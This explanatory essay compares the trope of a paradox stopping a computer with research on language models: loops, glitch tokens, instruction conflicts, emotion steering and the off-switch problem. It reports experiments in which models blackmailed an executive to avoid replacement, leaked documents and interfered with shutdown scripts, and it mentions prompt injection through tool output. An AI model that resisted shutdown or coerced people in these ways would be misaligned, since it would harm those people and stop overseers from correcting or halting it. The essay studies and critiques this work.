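Researchers have also asked models whether paradoxes bother them. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a set of 50 impossible tasks, such as finding a married bachelor without redefining either word. Each task ends with an instruction to reflect on any "internal sense of conflict or dissonance". A model might well reply that it feels torn, since the prompt encourages that answer, but a model that can describe its distress coherently has not broken down.

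### Replies that never finish

Repetition loops look much more like the trope. Language models sometimes keep repeating a sentence or string of digits, especially when they reason at length. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if the same long stretch of text appeared at least 20 times. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its replies, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%.

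Their explanation begins with small models that learn by imitating the output of larger ones. Suppose the larger model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier point 30% of the time. The small model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, so it spreads the 70% evenly across them:

0.70 ÷ 5 = 0.14

Restating the earlier point is still the most likely choice, with a probability of 0.30. At temperature zero the software selects it, and the next choice is much the same. At a higher temperature, another step can be selected by chance, and the loops mostly disappear. But the small models' replies are still longer than necessary, because the model still can't identify the useful step.

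One of the examples comes very close to the trope. A small model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake that led to a contradiction, then started again and repeated both several times. So a contradiction can help to keep a language model going in circles. But the model produced this contradiction itself, and it was a weak model with the randomness turned off.

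Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, designed 700 tasks to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits or listing every move in a long puzzle. The instructions told the models not to skip any steps. These are some of the results for reasoning models:

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
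| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, almost never got stuck repeating sentences, and neither did so on problems from the mathematics contest. One of the seven task types is called "Logical Paradox", but it is a puzzle about what different characters know, and none of the seven uses the liar sentence.

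Loops are hard to leave because the network gives a lot of weight to the most recent text when it predicts the next token, so once that text is repetitive, more repetition becomes the most likely prediction. Duan and colleagues found that sentence loops often follow a passage in which the model repeatedly reconsiders, with many sentences beginning "But" or "Wait". A detector that monitored the network's internal values predicted between 64% and 76% of these loops, typically about 35 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal replies, so a service that relied on it would interrupt a lot of useful work.

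A limit on reply length is cruder but always ends the loop. Like a watchdog timer, it does not have to detect the loop. If a service allows 32,000 tokens per reply and the model writes 100 tokens a second, a loop that starts immediately will end after 320 seconds, or a little over five minutes. The loop affects one request, and other copies of the model keep answering other people. Once the limit cuts the reply off, the copy that looped can take a new request.

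*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) shows how real limits vary, using 32,000 tokens for some models, 72,000 for GPT-5 and 112,000 for GPT-5.2. At the same speed, a loop could run for almost 19 minutes under the highest limit. If many people set off loops at once, they could slow a service for everybody, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might try this. A loop can do more damage in an agent, which might send the same email on every round, so engineers need to limit an agent's actions as well as the length of its output.

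### Rare tokens and a missing emoji

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain rare tokens made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave strangely. One was the username of a regular on a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. When they asked a model to repeat the name, it produced the word "distribute" instead. Other tokens led to evasions or insults.

This probably happened because OpenAI chose the list of tokens using text in which these names were common, then trained the model on text in which they appeared rarely or never. The model therefore had not learned what to do with them. These tokens are perhaps the nearest thing to a magic word that stops a computer, although the models kept producing text. OpenAI soon changed how ChatGPT handled them.

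Another odd failure became popular in September 2025, when people found that ChatGPT could repeatedly contradict itself when asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. It would say that the emoji existed, print a fish or a horse, correct itself and try again. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* quotes it writing "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all." The headline is probably a mistranslation, since the article describes a long, confused reply, not a shutdown. Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered the same question without this back-and-forth.

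Theia Vogel, a programmer, suggested that models treat the seahorse emoji as real partly because many people do. *llms and the seahorse emoji* notes that someone formally proposed one, but it was rejected in 2018. Before a model prints a token, it builds a list of numbers that represents what should come next, and the last part of the network compares this list with every available token. An explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?* describes the model combining "seahorse" with "emoji" and finding no token that fits. The nearest match might be a tropical fish. The model can't detect the poor match until the fish is in the text, and then it tries to correct itself.

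The simple question visibly confused the AI because of a factual error about a small picture, not because of a paradox. The model could take the next question as soon as its reply ended.

### Questions with a missing premise

In *The Prisoner*, Number Six destroys a computer with the incomplete question "Why?" Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models on similarly incomplete questions in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed a fact needed for the answer from school mathematics problems. In one, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres he runs without knowing the length of a sprint. A good reply would ask for the length.

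The table gives the average length of replies to the complete and incomplete problems, and how often each model pointed out that something was missing and declined to answer or asked for it:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, missing fact | Noticed and declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
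| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the problem had no answer, but the extra text helped little. GPT-4o did better than two of them and wrote less than it did on the complete problems. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the value of *a*, with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

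These models often identified the gap early, but then questioned that finding, generated guesses about what the user had meant and returned to the question. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training that does too little to encourage efficient thinking. Part of the cause is probably that nearly every mathematics question in training has an answer, so a model would learn to keep working until it finds one.

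Some newer models write shorter failed attempts when the problems are harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) measured the length of failed attempts at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even the lowest of these averages is about the length of a short novel. The problems were difficult rather than incomplete, so the result doesn't show whether newer models are better at noticing a missing fact.

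The trope's first claim, that a contradiction halts the machine, is mostly false for language models. They usually answer a paradox, though sometimes wrongly. They can get stuck on long calculations, hard problems and questions with missing information, but instead of stopping, they write too much, until a length limit ends the reply.

### Two orders that cannot both be obeyed

Goal conflicts are more common than paradoxes in ordinary use. A user might ask for a summary under 100 words that covers all twelve points in a report, without noticing that this is impossible. *ConInstruct* (2025) uses a collection of similarly contradictory requests to test whether models detect the conflict and how they resolve it. Earlier tests of instruction following were designed on the assumption that the instructions were consistent.

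Other tests give the model conflicting instructions from different sources. The company that builds a chatbot gives the model a "system prompt", standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An agent also reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, which may contain text that looks like an order. Developers therefore train models to follow a ranking in which the system prompt usually outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns.

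In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), models followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 84.6% of the time on average. They followed the user over conflicting text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring injected text meant to change the language or facts of a reply.

*OctoBench* (2026) includes 32 programming tasks for AI agents, each with exactly one pair of contradictory instructions, and checks the finished work to see which instruction the agent followed. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) offers an agent five tools, or five places to save a file, and records which it uses first. Both designs depend on agents usually acting on conflicting orders instead of freezing, because the agent's choice shows which order took priority.

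When an agent given conflicting orders silently picks one, the failure is harder to notice than a crash, just as a classifier's confident wrong label is. The agent may finish the job and report success, and its user may not learn of the conflict until the wrong file has been deleted.

### An agent at odds with its company

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, placed models in simulated companies and presented them with a much larger conflict. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep operating. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the researchers tested 16 models to show that the problem was not limited to Anthropic's own.

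In the main scenario, the agent managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. It then read messages showing the company was turning to a global strategy that conflicted with this goal. It also learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The agent could send emails without approval. It could accept its replacement, argue against it or threaten to reveal the affair.

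Anthropic reported these rates of blackmail when both pressures were present:

| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The threat of replacement makes it hard to say how much the goal conflict contributed. A second scenario separated the two. An agent could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared its assigned goal, and in some versions the company assured the agent that it would not be replaced. Some models still leaked the documents, so a goal conflict alone was sometimes enough to cause harmful behaviour. With neither a conflict nor a threat, such behaviour was rare.

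Critics usually object that the scenarios were contrived. The affair, the deadline and the lack of anybody else to turn to all appeared within a few emails, so blackmail was the obvious way to continue the story. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail somebody.

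Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This complicates the objection that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, because it should then have chosen blackmail more often when it recognised the fiction. But a model's stated belief does not reliably show how it reached its decision, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

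The objection also matters less to whether a conflict stops a machine. Anthropic designed the scenario to make the conflict as sharp as possible, and the agents kept reading, planning and sending emails, which was much worse for the executive than a crash would have been. Asimov's Herbie collapsed when he could not satisfy both of his duties, but these agents behaved more like HAL 9000, which treated its crew as an obstacle.

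### What emotional wording does

Researchers have tested the emotional version of the trope more directly, because many users believe a model works harder if they plead with it. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before otherwise identical questions. Each sentence expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise; one was "I feel like crying over this mess." The questions covered mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense and social situations.

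Most of the effects of adding an emotional sentence were tiny. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model answered 94.97% correctly without one and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Making the emotion "extreme" changed little on medical questions, and human-written sentences had much the same effect as model-written ones. Rephrasing the question did more harm, cutting the same DeepSeek model's score to 88.36% in the worst case. The effects of emotional sentences were largest and least consistent on questions about social situations, where somebody's mood may be relevant to the answer.

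Politeness makes little difference either. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite and very rude wording on three models and found small effects, most not statistically significant. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 88.6% of 570 questions correctly when the wording was fawning and 88.5% when it was very polite. Its replies were almost the same length in both cases.

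But accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, because Kirk is trying to stop the M-5. Patel and Liang (2026) found in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that encouraging and joyful wording made replies more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, meaning that the model agreed with the user more readily. Wording can sometimes also make a model follow its rules less strictly. These studies used single questions, and none tested whether guilt or grief could persuade an agent to abandon a task halfway through, as happens in "The Ultimate Computer".

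### Directions for joy and fear

Researchers have also looked for something like emotion inside the network. As a model reads, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern of changes to those numbers. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering the model, which means adding some of these directions to the numbers as it worked, changed its preferences and raised its rates of blackmail and of cheating on tasks.

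Van der Ben and her co-authors repeated part of this work on two small open models. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the models' internal numbers over nine short stories about it, then removed whatever also varied among neutral texts. In a simplified example, if joyful stories average (3, 5) and neutral texts differ from each other only in the first number, the direction for joy is (0, 5).

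The main difference among the 171 directions correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation was 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.81 in Claude. So the pattern is not unique to Claude, as one would expect if models learn it from human writing. But van der Ben and colleagues did not steer their models, so they could not tell whether either model uses these directions for anything.

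In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a model, Qwen3-8B, along emotional scales for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. They report effects on reasoning, safety and the decisions of agents, with small biases building up over many steps. Stronger steering did not always produce a larger effect. They also had to adjust the strength for each task, because even weak steering could make the text unstable on some tasks. This might be the closest real equivalent to an emotional breakdown, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which chat users do not have.

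In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the emotion directions from two small Qwen models and asked the models whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 percentage points more in one model, and 1.10 points more in the other, than when they made random changes of a similar size. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. The directions may therefore partly capture good and bad in general, rather than emotion specifically. None of this work shows that a model feels anything. A model could have a direction for fear simply because it has to represent fear to write about a frightened character.

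### One person and many copies

The trope's third claim is that one person can halt the machine by talking to it. A person can stop a chatbot's reply by pressing a button, but that is shutdown. Asking an agent to stop may also work, because developers train models to follow instructions and avoid harm. An agent might even respond to Kirk's argument if somebody showed it that its work was hurting people. It would then be agreeing to stop, for much the same reason as the M-5, whose designer had given it a conscience.

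Whether an agent obeys an order to stop depends on who gives it. Suppose a company's system prompt tells an agent to finish a job and gives users no right to stop it. If a user then tells it to stop, the ranking that McCauley and colleagues tested puts the company's instruction first. The more reliably a model follows that ranking, the harder it is for an outsider to persuade it to stop. Kirk, who was an outsider to Landru, would be arguing against the system prompt. Developers could let anyone halt an agent, but that would include competitors and pranksters.

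Even a successful argument affects only the copy of a language model that receives it. Kirk has to persuade only one mind per computer, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. A conversation with one copy doesn't change the weights they all share, and the other copies don't receive it. Copies that work together could pass the argument on in their messages, but it would have to work on each one. To stop them all, somebody has to act on the computers that run them.

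## Engineers and the off switch, 1951 to 2026

Cutting the power is the obvious alternative to arguing with a machine. Alan Turing mentioned it on BBC radio on May 15, 1951, three months before *Astounding* published Dickson's story about the computer on Venus. In the talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), he warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do. He thought the human species would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

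Turing gives the switch only half a sentence, and his "even if" leaves open whether it would work. He was more interested in human pride. In another lecture from about the same time, he went further. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". *Erewhon* is an 1872 novel about a country whose people destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would overtake them. Gonçalves (2023) quotes both lectures in *Irony with a Point* and reads Turing's remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who were protecting their own standing, though he thinks Turing did believe that such machines were possible. The lectures are therefore uncertain evidence of what Turing expected to happen when someone tried to turn a machine off.

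### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, who had expected a machine to answer Russell's paradox with an endless "yes", "no", thought the main difficulty was speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because it does only what its makers put into it. IBM had built checkers-playing machines that adjusted their own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

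Wiener argued that if people can't follow a machine's reasoning as fast as it acts, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared them to patients with ataxia, who may have working muscles but fall over because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. An operator may likewise have a working switch but no sign that it is time to use it. In his most practical example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output. The factory doesn't resist him, but he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it, and he goes bankrupt because nobody will buy the bottles.

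Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's intentions or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

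Samuel had a point about machines having no will, but Wiener's bottle factory has no will either and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel also conceded more than he may have meant to with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a machine could derive the aim of staying switched on from almost any task.

Neither man seems to have changed his view much. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called it "a level-headed assessment" in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers, and contrasted it with the 1960 article. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand unless people took a realistic attitude, and he blamed people's "intellectual laziness" rather than any ambition in machines.

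### An agent that lets people stop it

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument that Samuel's phrase had left open. Almost any task gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can't finish the task once somebody has switched it off. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, condensed this to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee robot could resist shutdown without fear, unlike HAL, which says it is afraid. Some engineers answered that a machine would resist only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself, but by Omohundro's argument an order for coffee might be enough.

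Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the desired property its name in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though it has reasons to resist. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, summarises their requirements for a shutdown button:

1. The system has an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button.
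2. It has no incentive to prevent anybody from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself.
4. It has an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

The third requirement is needed because a machine that tried to get itself shut off would be useless, and might even misbehave so that somebody would stop it. Meeting the second and third requirements together is surprisingly hard. If a robot scores 10 for finishing its job and 0 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 12, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If they set it at exactly 10, the robot is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

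An indifferent robot does not resist its operators, but it has no reason to keep the button working either. Carey points out that the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power, and a gain of 0.1 would be enough to make it take them. He also considers breaking ties in the human's favour, but a robot that is always indifferent would then defer to people about everything, so there would be little point in making it autonomous.

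The difficulty goes beyond badly chosen scores. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents that must respect the shutdown button and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to keep the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

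### The off-switch game

A year after the corrigibility paper, Russell and three colleagues tried making the robot unsure whether its plan was any good, instead of adjusting the score it gets for being off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

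Suppose the robot thinks that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, and allows the action only if it is good:

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting the human decide is best because the human removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better whenever, by its estimate, the action could be either good or bad. This holds even for a very confident robot, but the advantage is smaller. If the robot assigns a 99% chance to +10 and a 1% chance to −20, the expected value is 9.7 for acting and 9.9 for deferring, so the advantage falls from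 6 to 0.2.

Waiting for the human's decision helps the robot only if that decision carries information about the robot's plan. If a coin toss determined whether the robot in the table could go ahead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. In the model, a person pressing the switch differs from lightning striking the power line because the person has probably seen something wrong with the plan, while the lightning strike is unrelated to it.

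A robot that is certain of an action's value has a reason to bypass a human who sometimes wrongly refuses it. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth +10 and knows that the human wrongly refuses 10% of the time. It expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from deferring and 10 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to have an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong has the same reason to bypass the human.

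An uncertain robot also has reason to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. If the human overseeing the robot in the table makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. That is still better than switching itself off, which is worth 0, or acting without deferring, which is worth −2. The human would have to be wrong about 43% of the time before the robot did better by switching itself off.

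Kirk tries to destroy an already dangerous machine by creating doubt in it. In the off-switch game, the designers build doubt into the robot beforehand, which gives it a reason to let a person switch it off.

But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no information about what its owner wants has no basis for choosing which actions to propose, so it will be safe but useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

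### Where the argument breaks down

Carey's main objection is that the robot might contain a programming error. In his example, it can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either +2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that somebody typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot still listens to the human and updates its beliefs, but it takes the risky action either way, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

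The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human says. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to follow it. Carey then hard-coded the robot to stop when told, regardless of its calculations. If the human gives the right orders, the expected value rises to 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the instruction works, but Carey concludes that the earlier theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

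This is a strong objection because people need a switch most when the designers have made a mistake. In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to agree to stop depends on the designers having described human wishes correctly enough for the robot to learn them. A hard-coded stop depends on much less, and one small piece of software would be easier to check than everything a robot believes about what people want.

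Other objections apply even if the programming is correct. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

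Neth then makes Rob more confident, with values between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob thought a noisy line would make it mistake "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, it would expect to do better by not asking, even if it thought Alice was rational.

Neth's other objection is that a robot might prefer not to have the information. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises its average result. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can reasonably avoid evidence that might mislead it. Many people are cautious in this way and might want their machines to be too. The theorem also assumes that the robot is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation for complicated problems, so a sensible robot would allow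 for the possibility that it will fail to do this.

The human may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

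| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user should say no on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both parties want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

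If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that asking is always good enough when the machine can tell the human everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information, or giving the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. This can be a problem for real systems, because an agent may have read thousands of documents that its supervisor has not.

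Researchers also disagree about how to set up the game. The original used a specific formula for human error, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of errors that depends on what is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in the 2017 version doesn't learn the human's preferences, though learning them was the purpose of the original game.

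The result has survived, but only under certain conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but makes an exception for an agent that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and correctly sees people as the source of that goal. It also discusses a different proposal from 2016, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, for machines that learn from experience. If people keep interrupting a cleaning robot near the stairs, it may learn to avoid the people instead of the stairs. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods can ignore the effect of interruptions, but their guarantee holds only in the long run.

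### Testing whether language models accept shutdown

Developers do not build language models as players of the off-switch game. As Neth notes, nothing in the models' design obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether the models accept shutdown.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. Each model worked through a few easy math problems on a computer it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, it received notice that the computer was about to shut down, before it could finish. Some versions of the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown. The researchers counted how often it interfered so that it could continue.

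In the early results, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never interfered when told to allow the shutdown. Without the instruction, Claude interfered in 3 runs and Gemini in 9. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish later extended the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. Most of the variation was between models, and the highest rate of interference was 97%, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

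Small changes in wording had large effects. Models interfered less when the instruction was stronger and clearer, and more when the text suggested that they would never run again. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when the user gave it, even though developers train models to give the system prompt priority.

Unclear instructions may partly explain these results, which look like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had received two orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without a clear ranking. When they added that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the OpenAI models they tried stopped interfering. On this account, the test had accidentally created a goal conflict. Palisade's clearer instructions also reduced interference but did not eliminate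 it in every model, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

Training might account for some of the rest. Developers reward reasoning models for solving problems, including ones where a program crashes or a file is missing. A model trained this way may treat a shutdown as another obstacle to work around. This is close to Omohundro's argument, with a mathematics problem in place of the coffee. A model might also recognise an artificial test and treat the shutdown as part of the puzzle. The explanation matters because better wording would fix an ambiguous order but would do little about a habit learned in training.

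Staff could have stopped any of these models at any time, because the models ran on their developers' servers and only used the test computer to carry out tasks. The experiment therefore measured whether a model would comply with a shutdown, not whether it could prevent one. In 2026, Palisade reported that a language model controlling a physical robot dog also sometimes interfered when it detected somebody pressing a shutdown button, though somebody could still have removed the robot's battery.

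The models in the 2025 tests are now old, and a rate from one set of prompts is a poor guide to the rate from another. But the effect of wording is still a concern, because if whether a model stops depends on how an operator phrases the order, the operator needs another way to stop it. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, in which agents also faced replacement, raise the same concern.

### When switching off works

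Switching off a machine may not end the danger, even if the machine doesn't resist or its resistance fails. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that disconnecting an AI system is often practical and effective. They argue that it works when people detect the danger in time, can trace it to parts they can reach, and can interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard.

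Each condition can fail. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped his machines on any day, but he noticed the problem six months late. The staff of a company with agents on many computers might notice the damage at once but not know which agents to stop. For example, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the evaluation group METR. Dickson's Brain was easy to find and stop, but it was keeping two men from freezing.

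Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a hospital's AI system starts ordering the wrong doses of medicines, staff can switch it off in a minute. But by then suppliers may have shipped some of the orders, a second program may have changed the nurses' schedules to match, and some patients may have received the medicine. The shutdown prevents new orders, but staff still have to trace the old ones by hand.

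The hospital may also hesitate to use the switch, because stopping the system will hurt patients too if nobody remembers how to order medicines without it. Managers would still have the legal authority and the physical means to turn it off, but each year of dependence would make doing so more damaging. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, people who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures that specify who may order a shutdown. A backup can keep a hospital running, but one that repeats the same fault gives staff another system to find and stop.

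An automatic check can sometimes detect a problem before anyone understands it. The hospital could set a limit that blocks any order over twice the usual dose. This partly answers Wiener's worry about speed, since the limit works as fast as the system it controls. But it helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of, or that happen to trigger the same limit.

This conceptual analysis doesn't estimate how often the three conditions hold, but it does make the off switch something engineers can test. A company can check how long its staff take to notice a planted fault, whether they can list every running copy, and what else fails when they shut the system down. A company could fail all three tests even if it used Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot and the robot passed every test of its willingness to be switched off.

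### What engineers had read

Engineers writing about the off switch have often borrowed from fiction. Turing cited *Erewhon*. Wiener retold "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Neth mentions the apprentice and King Midas. In his reply, Samuel denied that a machine is a genie, responding to a story that Wiener had taken from the *Arabian Nights*.

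These borrowings are documented, but they don't show that the stories produced the beliefs. Wiener worried that learning machines would outpace their operators, and he could cite a checkers program as an example. The apprentice made the worry easy to explain. The choice of stories is still informative, because most of them are about magic that carries out a wish too literally, and none has a hero who defeats a machine with a paradox. Wiener's article does mention the paradox of a barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself. He uses it to show that a player can't look for the best policy at every level of strategy at once, and he doesn't suggest that it would stop a machine.

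Asking researchers directly is a better method. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard did this in *What AI Researchers Read*, an interview study published in 2023. Researchers said fiction had influenced their choice of career and how they thought about the social side of their work. Interviews like these show what people remember and consider important, but not what they would have believed if they had read something else. The study was also about reading in general, not about shutdown.

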